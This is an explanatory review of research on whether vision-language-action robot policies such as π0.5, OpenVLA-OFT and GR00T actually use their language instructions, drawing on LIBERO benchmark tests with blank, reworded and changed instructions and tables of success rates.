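# Do robot policies follow their language instructions? Vision-language-action models that ignore or misread what they are told

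## How robots are trained to follow instructions, and how obedience is tested

A vision-language-action model (VLA model) is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Roboticists call any rule for choosing movements a policy. Most VLA policies begin as vision-language models, which have already learned from images and text on the web. Developers then train them further on recordings of robots at work. They hope the model will use what it learned about words and objects from the web to guide the movements it learns from the recordings.

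The best of these policies complete well over 90% of their tasks on standard simulated tests. But several research groups have found that some of the same policies carry out the familiar task even when the instruction is blank, scrambled or names a different object. It is therefore unclear what the instruction does inside such a policy, and whether it sets the policy's goal at all. Much of the disagreement stems from how the policies learn and what a given test can detect.

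### Learning from demonstrations

VLA models typically learn by imitation. A person steers a robot arm through a task by remote control while software records the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the movements the person commanded. A written instruction labels the recording. Training adjusts the network to assign a high probability to the recorded movement, given the same images and instruction.

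In symbols, the policy is a conditional probability distribution π(a | o, ℓ): the probability of action a, given observation o and instruction ℓ. The observation holds one or more images and the joint positions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, state the usual training objective, which in slightly simplified form is

maximise over θ: E₍ₐ, ₒ, ℓ₎ ∼ D [ log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) ]

θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and D for the set of demonstrations. The bracketed term is the log-probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action, and E is its average over the recorded moments.

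This objective does not directly reward obedience. The instruction is useful in training only where it helps predict the demonstrator's next movement, which may be a small part of an episode. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the example of a robot that must scoop a named ingredient into a bowl. The words may become critical only once the robot has grasped the spoon and must move to the correct ingredient.

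### How a VLA model is assembled

A VLA model usually has a backbone and an action module. The backbone is a vision-language model that converts image patches and pieces of text into a common internal format. The action module uses the backbone's output and the robot's state to produce movements. It generally produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the robot carries out before the policy computes new ones.

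Action modules differ in how they generate the chunk. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* describes the older method, in which the network divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins and predicts a bin much as a language model predicts a word. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) contrasts such discrete outputs with direct regression, where the network outputs the numbers themselves, and with flow matching. Flow matching takes more explaining. During training, software mixes a demonstrated chunk a with random noise ε,

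a_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τa, with τ between 0 and 1,

and the action module learns to predict the difference a − ε, which is the direction from the noise to the demonstration. It makes that prediction from the mixture, the value of τ and the backbone's encoding of images and instruction. At run time the module starts from pure noise and moves in small steps along the direction it predicts, until it arrives at a chunk the robot can execute.

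Four models recur in the research on instruction following:

- OpenVLA-OFT, by Kim and colleagues at Stanford, is a policy with 7 billion parameters that uses direct regression and chunks of eight steps.
- π0 comes from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, joined a 3-billion-parameter backbone to a flow-matching module of 300 million parameters, which outputs chunks of 50 steps.
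- π0.5 is its successor, with a similar design and a much wider mix of training data.
- GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released for humanoid robots, has 3 billion parameters in all and a 32-layer action module that also uses flow matching.

The models differ in where the instruction can influence the movements. In π0.5, the action module shares its attention layers with the backbone, so it can draw on the encoded instruction throughout. GR00T N1.7 keeps the action module separate from the backbone and connects them through dedicated layers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) reports that, by default, GR00T N1.7's action module can access the language part only at every fourth layer. Neither model has a separate component that matches words to objects. The full π0.5 system first writes out a subtask such as "pick up the plate", then generates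 movements from the observation and that subtask, so an instruction to clear the kitchen affects the arm only through the subtask text.

*ScaleVLA* (2026) uses the same general design at a much larger scale, attaching an action module of the GR00T N1.7 type to a frozen backbone of 552 billion parameters. A larger backbone can give the action module a better representation of the instruction, but whether the module uses it still depends on the demonstrations.

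Policies learn from those demonstrations in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses a broad range of data. π0 learned from over 10,000 hours of robot data, and the base model of OpenVLA-OFT learned from about a million recorded episodes. The second, fine-tuning, adapts the policy to one robot and a few tasks, often with very little data. Kim and colleagues trained a separate policy for each group of ten simulated tasks, using at most 500 demonstrations per group. Most reports of ignored instructions concern fine-tuned policies.

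### The four LIBERO suites

Most of the evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). It was designed to study lifelong learning, meaning how a robot retains old skills while it acquires new ones, and language was a side issue. Each task consists of an instruction, a starting arrangement of objects and a success check, and comes with 50 human demonstrations. The check depends only on the state of the simulated world, not on how the policy brought it about. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", it tests whether the drawer is open and the bowl is inside.

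Researchers on VLA models normally report results on four suites of ten tasks.

In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the robot must put a black bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies the target by its location. The arrangement changes across the ten tasks, and *AxisGuide* (2026) maps a typical region for the target bowl in each.

In LIBERO-Object, the robot has to put a grocery item in a basket. The instructions listed in *TGRPO* (2025) share one template ("pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket") and differ only in the item: cream cheese, salad dressing, butter, milk. According to *SemanticVLA* (2025), the object types vary while the positions stay constant.

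LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same places for all ten tasks and changes only the requested outcome. With the same picture, the robot may be told to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove.

LIBERO-Long has ten longer tasks that mix the other kinds of variation.

In Goal, ten instructions share one scene. In Spatial, Object and Long, each scene goes with a single task, so a policy that recognises the scene already has the information it needs, as Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce*. These scenes can still allow other tasks. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that in 50 of the 90 possible ordered pairs of Object tasks, the first task's scene also contains the second task's target. For example, the alphabet soup may be in view in a scene whose demonstrations never involve picking it up.

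Liu and colleagues found an early hint that LIBERO requires little understanding of language. When they replaced the encoded instructions with encodings of bare labels such as "Task 5", the learner did no worse. They explained that the instructions served only to distinguish the tasks. However, they ran the comparison on LIBERO-Long, where the tasks can already be distinguished by the scene, so the result is equally consistent with a policy that uses the text as a label and one that ignores it.

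### Ten scenes with one task each, and one scene with ten tasks

Suppose a policy moves flawlessly but never reads the instruction. It is then a function of the observation alone, π(a | o).

If a policy is tested in ten scenes, each with only one task, it can score 100% by recognising each scene and doing the task that goes with it, without using the instruction.

Now give it one scene with ten equally frequent tasks. The observation at the start is the same every time, so the policy can only choose task i with some fixed probability qᵢ, whatever the instruction. The instruction asks for task i one time in ten. The expected score is

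(1/10)q₁ + (1/10)q₂ + … + (1/10)q₁₀ = 1/10,

because the probabilities add up to one. Always doing the same task gives 10%, and so does choosing at random. More generally, with k equally frequent tasks in a scene, a policy that ignores language can score at most 1/k, the ceiling that Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, build into their own benchmark. If some tasks are more frequent than others, the ceiling is the share of the most frequent one.

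Lian and colleagues trained a policy without any instructions and tested it on the LIBERO benchmark. It scored 90.2% on the Spatial suite, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, but 9.8% on Goal.

A policy that follows every instruction would also score 100% on the ten separate scenes. It would make the same movements in that test as the policy that ignores instructions, so repeating the test cannot distinguish them. The two differ only on pairings of scene and instruction that the test leaves out, such as scene 1 with the instruction for task 2. Success on a scene's original task, the one demonstrated there during training, therefore cannot show by itself that the instruction had any effect. LIBERO's ordinary evaluation uses these familiar pairings, and its test tasks repeat the training tasks apart from slight shifts in the objects' starting positions (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *LIBERO-PRO*).

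The training score has the same blind spot. Information theory measures the uncertainty about the instruction, once the scene is known, by the conditional entropy H(ℓ | o). The information that actions and instructions share beyond what the scene already gives away cannot exceed it:

I(a; ℓ | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | o, a) ≤ H(ℓ | o).

When each scene has only one task, H(ℓ | o), the entropy of the instruction given the observation, is zero, and the instruction cannot help predict the action. With ten equally frequent tasks in one scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) relates this entropy to training loss. If H(ℓ | o) is at most some small number ε, the best policy that sees only the images has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy that also sees the instruction. A learned rule that infers the task from the scene, making the instruction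 unnecessary, is called a vision shortcut.

The inequality shows that ignoring the instruction worsens a policy's fit to the demonstrations only slightly, if at all. It does not establish the paper's conclusion that training will end in this shortcut because it is simpler. Whether a real network learns to follow the instruction or ignore it may depend on its pre-training, its design and the rest of its data, and has to be determined by experiment.

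LIBERO-Goal is more informative. A policy that scores 97% on it must be using the instruction, since it could not otherwise score much above 10%. But the suite has only ten fixed instructions, so the policy may have learned to link each whole sentence to a demonstrated behaviour without working out what the words ask for in the scene before it.

### Tests that change the instruction or the scene

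To test robots beyond the familiar pairings, researchers change one input and watch what the robot does. They compare the result with what a grounded policy would do, meaning one that connects words and phrases to the objects, places or relations they refer to. Chen and colleagues write such a policy as π(a | g(o, r(ℓ))), where r(ℓ) is what the instruction ℓ refers to and g finds it in the observed scene o. If the instruction names the butter, a grounded policy locates the butter and acts on it, wherever it is.

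Chen and colleagues also distinguish nuisance changes, which leave the correct action the same, from counterfactual changes, which make a different action correct. A policy can succeed under every nuisance change by repeating what it did before, so averaging results over both kinds of change can make a rigid policy look robust.

In a paraphrase test, the experimenter rewords the instruction but keeps its meaning, so a grounded policy should behave as before. Wulff and Cangelosi use synonyms and also more general terms, such as "fruit" for "apple", which are harmless only when the scene contains a single fruit. A policy that ignores all words would pass this test perfectly, so passing is little evidence that a policy follows instructions. A failure is more informative because it shows that the text affects the robot's movements in some way.

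Target replacement keeps the scene fixed but changes the instruction to name another object within reach. A grounded policy should respond to this counterfactual change by going to the newly named object. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark built largely on such changes. Hou and Zhao's instructions may also change the destination, the spatial description that singles out one of two bowls, or the action, such as opening a drawer instead of moving a bowl. They checked in the simulator that each new task was physically possible, so failures can't be explained by the task being impossible.

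A position swap does the reverse, keeping the instruction fixed while objects trade places. This is also counterfactual, because the instruction still refers to the same object but the arm has to move somewhere else. A grounded policy should follow the object to its new place. But the swap tests something narrower than obedience, because a policy that has learned to fetch the salad dressing in this kind of scene, and recognizes it by its appearance, would pass even if it ignored the instruction.

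Blank and nonsense instructions fit neither category, since they leave no right action to compare with. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) defines the blank test as replacing the instruction with an empty value. For the nonsense test, Zhou and colleagues used strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd". In either case, a grounded policy has no basis for choosing a task, so it might reasonably stay still or do anything the scene allows. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a milder variant, the command "do something", which the original task would satisfy.

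A robot that completes the original task when given a blank instruction has not disobeyed, but its success shows that the policy did not need the words to select and perform that task. Low scores are harder to interpret. On Goal, the layout alone forces scores down. Elsewhere, the policy may have been relying on the instruction, or the empty string may have disrupted a network that was not fine-tuned on empty instructions. Lian and colleagues avoid the second possibility by training without instructions from the start, but their experiment then measures how much the scene reveals about the task, not how an ordinary VLA model uses its text.

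The table sets out what three idealised policies would do. All three move competently and differ only in how they settle on a task.

| Test | Right action | Grounded policy | Policy that sees only the scene | Instruction-keyed retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or nonsense instruction | Undefined | No basis for choosing | Original task | Whichever stored instruction the text happens to resemble |
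| Paraphrase | Unchanged | Original task | Original task | Original task, if the wording is close enough |
| Target replacement | Changed | Newly named object | Original task | Original task or another demonstrated one |
| Position swap | Changed | Same object, new place | Same object or old place, depending on what it tracks | Demonstrated movement towards the old place |

A real policy may not match any one column, and a single row is seldom enough to tell which column it most resembles. The target-replacement row is the most informative, because the grounded policy behaves differently from both of the others in that test.

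Even so, the success rate on the instructed task misses much of what target replacement can reveal. For example, a robot may reach for the right object and drop it. Fang and colleagues therefore add a grounding rate, which counts the trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, even if the robot doesn't finish the task. They also score every trial against the original task. If success is low on the instructed task and high on the original one, the robot has competently done the wrong thing. This may be a case of goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal that fitted the training data but was not the intended one. If both success rates are low, the new instruction may only have disrupted the policy's behavior.

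Two scores still don't show when the robot carries out a third task, one that it learned under a different instruction. To identify such cases, Chen and colleagues labelled each of 381 trials of π0.5 by comparing it with the requested behaviour, the original behaviour and the other demonstrated tasks. A second person independently labelled 117 of the trials. The two sets of labels agreed well beyond chance on whether the robot had fallen back on a familiar behaviour (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

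## The view that the scene decides and the instruction is ignored

The simplest explanation for why a robot disregards its instruction is that its fine-tuned policy infers the task from the camera images and so makes almost no use of the text. Two papers from October 2025 argue this most strongly.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the LIBERO-Object instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx". The arm followed nearly the same path and still went for the salad dressing. They concluded that "the instruction input contributes little to the decision-making process", but they demonstrated this on only one task and gave no success rates.

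*LIBERO-Plus* found that OpenVLA-OFT's average score fell from 97.1% to 81.5% when a language model reworded the instructions, compared with 59.7% when the researchers moved the camera and 37.2% when they changed the arm's starting pose. The smaller drop for reworded instructions could mean that the policy understands language well enough to cope with new wordings, picks out a few keywords, or hardly uses the text. To find out, the researchers replaced the instruction with an empty string. OpenVLA-OFT kept almost all of its Object score, and they described it as "behaving more like a Vision-Action (VA) model". When they named a different object in the same scene, the arm still tended to fetch the original one.

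Fang and colleagues saw the same tendency when they mapped where π0.5's gripper closed over 50 trials in scenes with several objects. Without an instruction, the grasps still clustered around the object that the robot had learned to pick up in that scene.

### Why training could produce a vision shortcut

Fang and colleagues and Lian and colleagues both explain the behaviour with Bayes' rule, which separates what the scene contributes to the choice of movement from what the instruction adds:

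P(a | o, ℓ) = P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o) / P(ℓ | o)

P(a | o) is the probability that a demonstrator makes movement a in scene o, averaged over all the instructions recorded there. P(ℓ | a, o) is the probability that the instruction was ℓ, given the scene and the movement. The denominator is the probability of the instruction given the scene alone. It is the same for every movement, so Fang and colleagues leave it out and write P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o).

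Suppose a scene has ten equally frequent tasks, and only one of them, turning on the stove, begins with a reach for the knob. Without the instruction, the probability of that reach, P(a | o), is 0.1. If the demonstrator reaches for the knob, the instruction must have been "turn on the stove", so P(ℓ | a, o) is 1, while P(ℓ | o) is 0.1. The formula gives 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1, so the instruction makes the reach ten times as likely.

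Now take a scene in which every demonstration carries the instruction to pick up the alphabet soup. P(ℓ | o) is 1, and P(ℓ | a, o) is also 1 for every movement that occurs in the data. The two cancel, leaving

P(a | o, ℓ) = P(a | o).

Lian and colleagues argue that when the instructions in training data add nothing to what the scene already reveals, the policy learns to rely on vision alone. Their proposed remedy, LangForce, rewards actions that carry information about the instruction beyond what the images reveal.

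However, Bayes' rule describes only the pairings of scene and instruction that occur in the demonstrations. If nobody recorded an instruction to pick up the butter in the soup scene, P(ℓ | o) is zero for that instruction and the formula divides zero by zero. The same is true of a blank instruction. A policy that fetches the soup whatever the text, one that would fetch the butter on request, and one that freezes at any unfamiliar sentence can all fit the demonstrations equally well. To predict that the policy will fetch the soup whatever the text, the argument needs a further premise about how networks learn.

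Fang and colleagues suggest a reason why the scene might outweigh the instruction. An instruction typically enters the network as a few dozen tokens, the small pieces into which the model divides its input, while the images supply hundreds or thousands. Robot datasets also contain less variety in their text than in their images. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* similarly proposes that detailed visual input dominates the training signal. However, its mathematical analysis assumes that the weights on visual features are much larger than those on language features, so it cannot show that vision dominates in a real policy. Showing that requires tests of the policy's behaviour.

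### What happens when the instruction disappears

Two more studies extend the evidence beyond OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave blank instructions to five VLA models, including X-VLA (about a billion parameters), the smaller SmolVLA, and GR00T N1.5 (an earlier version of GR00T N1.7). In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced either the object names or the whole instruction. They tested two VLA models and the world-action models FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which are robot policies that also learn to predict future images as a basis for choosing actions.

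The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the original task. With their true instructions, these policies score between 83% and 100%. A dash means the study gives no result for that suite.

| Policy | Instruction at test time | Study | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank | Fang and colleagues | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
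| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank | Grant and colleagues | 58.0 | 96.0 | 12.0 | – |
| π0 | Blank | Fang and colleagues | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0 | "Do something" | *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 |
| π0.5 | Blank | Fang and colleagues | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0.5 | Blank | Grant and colleagues | 55.0 | 31.6 | 5.8 | 56.6 |
| π0.5 | "Do something" | *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* | 47.8 | 56.2 | 10.8 | 72.8 |
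| π0.5 | Random nouns | Jiang and colleagues | 99.0 | 96.6 | 81.5 | 94.2 |
| π0.5 | Random sentence | Jiang and colleagues | 66.4 | 64.9 | 11.7 | 78.6 |
| X-VLA | Blank | Grant and colleagues | 48.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 28.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Blank | Grant and colleagues | – | 70.0 | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Random nouns | Jiang and colleagues | 96.6 | 94.4 | 75.2 | 87.4 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Random sentence | Jiang and colleagues | 53.2 | 52.8 | 4.0 | 59.6 |
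| FastWAM | Random nouns | Jiang and colleagues | 73.6 | 92.6 | 49.0 | 82.2 |
| FastWAM | Random sentence | Jiang and colleagues | 37.4 | 87.0 | 4.8 | 47.6 |
| LingBot-VA | Random nouns | Jiang and colleagues | 90.4 | 83.4 | 61.4 | 89.6 |
| LingBot-VA | Random sentence | Jiang and colleagues | 75.2 | 49.2 | 12.0 | 79.8 |

OpenVLA-OFT's result on Object is the strongest evidence for this view. Its score barely changes without an instruction, so the images alone were enough for it to choose and carry out the task. π0.5 also completes the original task in more than half of the trials on Spatial and Long when the instruction is blank.

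The results in the Goal column rule out the strongest form of this view. Every policy scores well above 90% with the true instruction, but 12% or less when the instruction is blank, random or just "do something". The ten tasks share the same scene, so the policies must be using the text to choose among them.

The Goal scores also indicate how well a robot performs without an instruction. The scene and the blank text are the same for all ten tasks, so the robot's behaviour cannot depend on which task's success check the simulator applies. If a trial rarely satisfies more than one check, the score is about a tenth of the probability that the robot completes any of the ten demonstrated tasks. In Fang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 scored 10.2%, which implies that it completed one of the ten in practically every trial, so it could still carry out tasks but had no basis for choosing between them.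 π0 scored 3.4%, which implies that it completed one in only about a third of the trials, so the blank instruction also impaired its ability to carry out a task.

### A conflicting result on Goal and Long

*LIBERO-Plus* reports that when instructions were blank, OpenVLA-OFT's score fell substantially only on Long, which the paper attributes to longer tasks needing more guidance. Fang and colleagues found the opposite with the official versions of the same policy, which scored 10.0% on Goal and 85.0% on Long.

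The *LIBERO-Plus* result is hard to accept as it stands. The tasks in Goal share one scene, so a policy without the instruction can succeed only about 10% of the time, whichever checkpoint (saved version of the network) is used.

An error in the experiment or its presentation could explain the conflict. The results for Goal and Long may have been swapped, or the real instruction may still have reached the policy during the Goal trials. Both explanations are guesses based on the numbers. A swap would fit them well, because OpenVLA-OFT also has exactly one very large drop in Fang and colleagues' results.

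### Does a policy use the text only when it has to?

Grant and colleagues defend a weaker version of the view, that policies encode the instruction but use it only when they cannot determine the goal from the scene. This would explain why blank instructions hurt performance most on Goal.

They found a similar pattern on MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks graded by difficulty. Removing the instruction lowered SmolVLA's score from 85% to 82% on the easy tasks and from 62% to 41% on the hard ones, where it is harder to tell the task from the scene.

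Grant and colleagues also tested whether the missing text was what kept the policies from choosing the right task. They left the instruction blank and edited the backbone's internal activity at the positions where the instruction would normally go. This restored the choice of task in four of the five models, all except OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action module. Random edits of the same size and edits taken from the wrong task did not restore it.

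But the weaker version does not explain the differences between policies. On Object, every scene goes with a single task, so any policy that used the text only when necessary should keep its score without the correct instruction. In Grant and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT still scored 96.0%, but π0.5 fell to 31.6%. The SmolVLA version trained for LIBERO failed all 500 trials, although it scored 89.2% with the correct instruction. The version trained for MetaWorld, by contrast, hardly needed the text on easy tasks. How much a policy depends on the text must therefore also reflect its training.

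The size of the effect differs between studies even for the same policy. On Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT scored 83.2% without an instruction in one study and 58.0% in the other. The second figure comes from only 50 trials, which may explain part of the gap. On Object, π0.5 scored 31.6% in Grant and colleagues' tests and 56.6% in Fang and colleagues'. Grant and colleagues ran 500 trials per suite but started every trial of a task from the same arrangement of objects, and such choices of procedure may account for some of the difference. The collapse on Goal is much more consistent than the other results.

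### Missing information or a disrupted network

π0 is the clearest counterexample among the widely used policies. Fang and colleagues found that its average score fell from 94.2% to 18.5% without instructions. On Object it fell from 98.8% to 26.8%, even though a policy that ignored the text could have carried on as before.

Either π0 relied on the instruction although the scene would have been enough, or the unfamiliar input disrupted the network.

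*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* helps separate the two. In one test, each word of the instruction had an 80% chance of being replaced by a mask symbol. π0 scored an average of 7.8% in this test, compared with 25.2% when the instruction was blank. On Spatial, the scores were 0.8% and 29.8%.

π0 did worse with masked instructions than with blank ones, even though an instruction with a few words left contains at least as much information about the task as an empty one. Missing information can't be the only problem, so the masks themselves must have caused some of the drop in performance.

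In the same paper, a version of π0 trained on many rewordings of each instruction averaged 52.8% with 80% of the words masked. The more varied training text made π0 much less sensitive to damaged instructions, which again suggests that the original policy was reacting to unfamiliar text. π0.5 does not show the same sign of disruption. It averaged 55.5% with most words masked and 50.1% with a blank instruction.

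The command "do something" contains no strange symbols, yet both policies averaged close to their blank scores, 26.3% for π0 and 46.9% for π0.5. So the losses do not require an empty instruction. But the command is also unlike the instructions in the fine-tuning data, and the test cannot separate the effects of vagueness and unfamiliarity.

The disruption shows that the text affects π0, because no string of characters could impair the movements of a policy that ignored its instructions. But π0's low scores are not evidence that it understood the original instruction, because a policy can be sensitive to words without linking them to what they refer to.

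### Random nouns and random sentences

Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of corrupting the instruction. In one test, software replaced each object name it recognized from a fixed list with a random noun, such as "volcano" or "umbrella". In the other, it replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence built from a template, like "Please inspect the purple lamp carefully."

With random nouns in place of object names, π0.5 still scored 99.0% on Spatial and GR00T N1.7 scored 96.6%. The list of replaceable names includes "bowl", "plate" and "ramekin", so evidently neither policy needed most of the words that identify objects in this suite. Random sentences, however, reduced the scores to 66.4% and 53.2% in the same scenes. A policy that ignored the text would have scored the same in both tests.

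The difference may come from the words left after the nouns are replaced. The instruction keeps its familiar frame, "pick up the … and place it on the …", and words such as "black" and "next to". These may be enough to keep a policy running normally while it picks its target from the images. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiment does not test the frame separately from the other remaining words.

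The noun test is weaker evidence on Object and Goal because its list of 45 names leaves out "ketchup", "milk", "soup" and "stove". An instruction to put the ketchup in the basket might become one to put the ketchup in the volcano, which still names the object to pick up. "Turn on the stove" would not change. π0.5's 81.5% on Goal therefore does not show that it can choose among the ten tasks without object names.

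Some random sentences only describe a scene, and others ask the robot to observe one object without touching another. A robot that understood such a sentence might well do nothing, so a low score doesn't indicate poor understanding. A high score does show that the robot didn't need the original instruction. FastWAM's 87.0% on Object with random sentences is therefore good evidence for a vision shortcut, even though the same policy fell to 37.4% on Spatial.

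### Which parts of the instruction matter on Goal

In the masking experiment, π0.5's score on Goal fell as more of the instruction was masked. It scored 97.2% with the full instruction, 89.6% with an average of 20% of the words masked, 67.6% with 40%, 43.4% with 60%, 24.6% with 80%, and 11.4% with all of them masked. On Long, where the scene reveals the task, it still scored 74.0% with 80% of the words masked.

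Word order matters far less. When the researchers shuffled the words of each instruction, π0.5 still scored 94.8% on Goal and π0 scored 91.6%. A few distinctive words, in any order, are enough to tell the ten Goal instructions apart.

These results fit the keyword explanation, in which the policy recognises a familiar instruction by a few of its words and carries out the behaviour that went with it in training. *LIBERO-Plus* considered this unlikely because some rewordings that replaced object names with descriptions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's performance only slightly. But about three quarters of its reworded tests come from Spatial, Object and Long, where a policy could succeed without reading the instruction. A small average drop across the four suites therefore cannot rule out that the policy relies on keywords on Goal.

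## The view that the instruction picks a memorized behaviour

On LIBERO-Goal, policies need the text to choose among ten tasks, but a few distinctive words in any order are enough. Chen and colleagues propose an account that would explain both facts, in which a fine-tuned policy uses its instruction as a key to select one of the behaviours it learned from the demonstrations. The policy would then carry out that behaviour using its cameras, even if the instruction asks for something else in the present scene. With this instruction-keyed retrieval, unlike with a vision shortcut, changing the words can change what the robot does.

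### A grounded policy and a lookup policy

Chen and colleagues contrast two idealised policies. The first is the grounded policy,

π(a | g(o, r(ℓ))).

As before, r(ℓ) is what the instruction refers to, and g finds it in the observed scene.

The second is a lookup policy,

π(a | k(ℓ)), with k(ℓ) = argmin over j of d(f(ℓ), f(ℓⱼ)).

ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the instructions that appear in the demonstrations. The function f turns an instruction into a list of numbers inside the network, and d measures the distance between two such lists. "Argmin" picks the j with the smallest distance. So k(ℓ) identifies the demonstrated instruction most similar to the one given, and the policy performs the behaviour recorded under it.

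Suppose the demonstrated tasks include moving the cream cheese into the bowl and setting the bowl on the cabinet, and a user asks the robot to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. A grounded policy would find the cream cheese and carry it there. A lookup policy can only choose between whole behaviours, so it either puts the cream cheese in the bowl or puts the bowl on the cabinet.

In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) tested π0 on 20 recombined tasks like this one. The model succeeded in only 9% of trials, although it could already make the necessary movements. When Li gave it one familiar instruction and switched to another halfway through, the success rate rose to 69%.

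The lookup formula deliberately leaves out the scene for simplicity. Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 still adjusts its reach when its chosen object has moved 10 cm. On their account, the instruction selects the behaviour and vision guides its execution.

### Why the demonstrations fit both policies

In LIBERO's demonstrations, the movements for each instruction vary little. If the salad dressing is always in nearly the same place, a policy that locates it will move in nearly the same way as one that reaches for its usual place.

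Chen and colleagues make the same point mathematically for flow matching, in which the action module learns to predict a − ε from the noisy mixture a_τ. Under a squared-error loss, the best possible prediction v* is the average of that difference, given everything the network can see:

v*(a_τ, τ, o, ℓ) = E[a − ε | a_τ, τ, o, ℓ].

If k(ℓ) almost determines the demonstrated movement, the scene adds little to the prediction:

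E[a − ε | a_τ, τ, o, ℓ] ≈ E[a − ε | a_τ, τ, k(ℓ)].

A network that computes only the right-hand side has almost as low a loss as one that works out what the instruction refers to in the scene. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to become grounded.

Like the argument from Bayes' rule, this shows only which policies training could produce. Outside Goal, a policy that ignores the text would fit the demonstrations just as well, so only tests of behaviour can distinguish the three possibilities.

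The argument implies that more demonstrations of the same kind should not help much, a point Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) also make in *PerturBot*. Chen and colleagues tested it by training π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the LIBERO demonstrations. Between the smallest and largest sets, success after a position swap rose from 36.0% to 40.2% on Goal and fell from 39.6% to 23.8% on Object. In every suite, success on changed tasks and swapped positions stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the familiar tasks. But they trained only one model on each amount of data, and the largest set was only four times the size of the smallest, so the result is weak evidence about much larger datasets. Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes.

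### Success when the right action stays the same, and when it changes

Chen and colleagues measured success on *LIBERO-PRO* after correcting a code error that had kept changed instructions from reaching the policy. The original action still works when the instruction is reworded or the objects look different, but swapped positions and new tasks require a different action. The table gives success rates in percent, from 500 trials per cell.

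| Suite | Policy | Unchanged | Reworded | New appearance | Positions swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | π0.5 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Spatial | GR00T N1.7 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 1.2 | 51.4 |
| Object | π0.5 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Object | GR00T N1.7 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Goal | π0.5 | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Goal | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 76.0 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
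| Long | π0.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| Long | GR00T N1.7 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 54.6 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

Within each suite, both policies did better under either harmless change than under either change that required a new action. *Ground, Guide, Act* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a separate 8,000-trial run of π0.5. The policy scored 92.0% with reworded instructions and 80.2% with new appearances, but 22.2% with swapped positions and 25.2% with new tasks.

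The new tasks were mostly possible. For Object, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that read the target from the instruction and received the objects' true positions from the simulator. It completed 90 of 100 new-task trials, while π0.5's success rate was 11.0%.

However, a policy that ignored its instructions could produce a similar division. Researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations from success rates unless they also record what the robot did when it failed.

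### What the robot did in 381 trials

Chen and colleagues compiled such a record in their 381 labelled trials of π0.5.

On Goal, they changed the verb, the object, the destination or several of these at once, and in three trials shortened the instruction to its first step. On Long, they replaced one of the two target objects, the destination or the whole instruction. On Spatial, they changed the object, the destination or the description of the bowl's location, moving the bowl to match the new description. On Object, they kept the instruction the same and moved the objects.

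They used seven labels, some of which distinguished clear matches from approximate ones. The table combines these and gives the number of trials with each outcome.

| Suite | Trials | Original task | Another demonstrated task | Mixture of tasks | Changed task | No coherent movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
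| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| All | 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

In 69% of the trials, the robot performed the original task, another demonstrated task or a mixture of familiar tasks. It carried out the changed task, exactly or nearly, in 27%, and moved incoherently in 4%.

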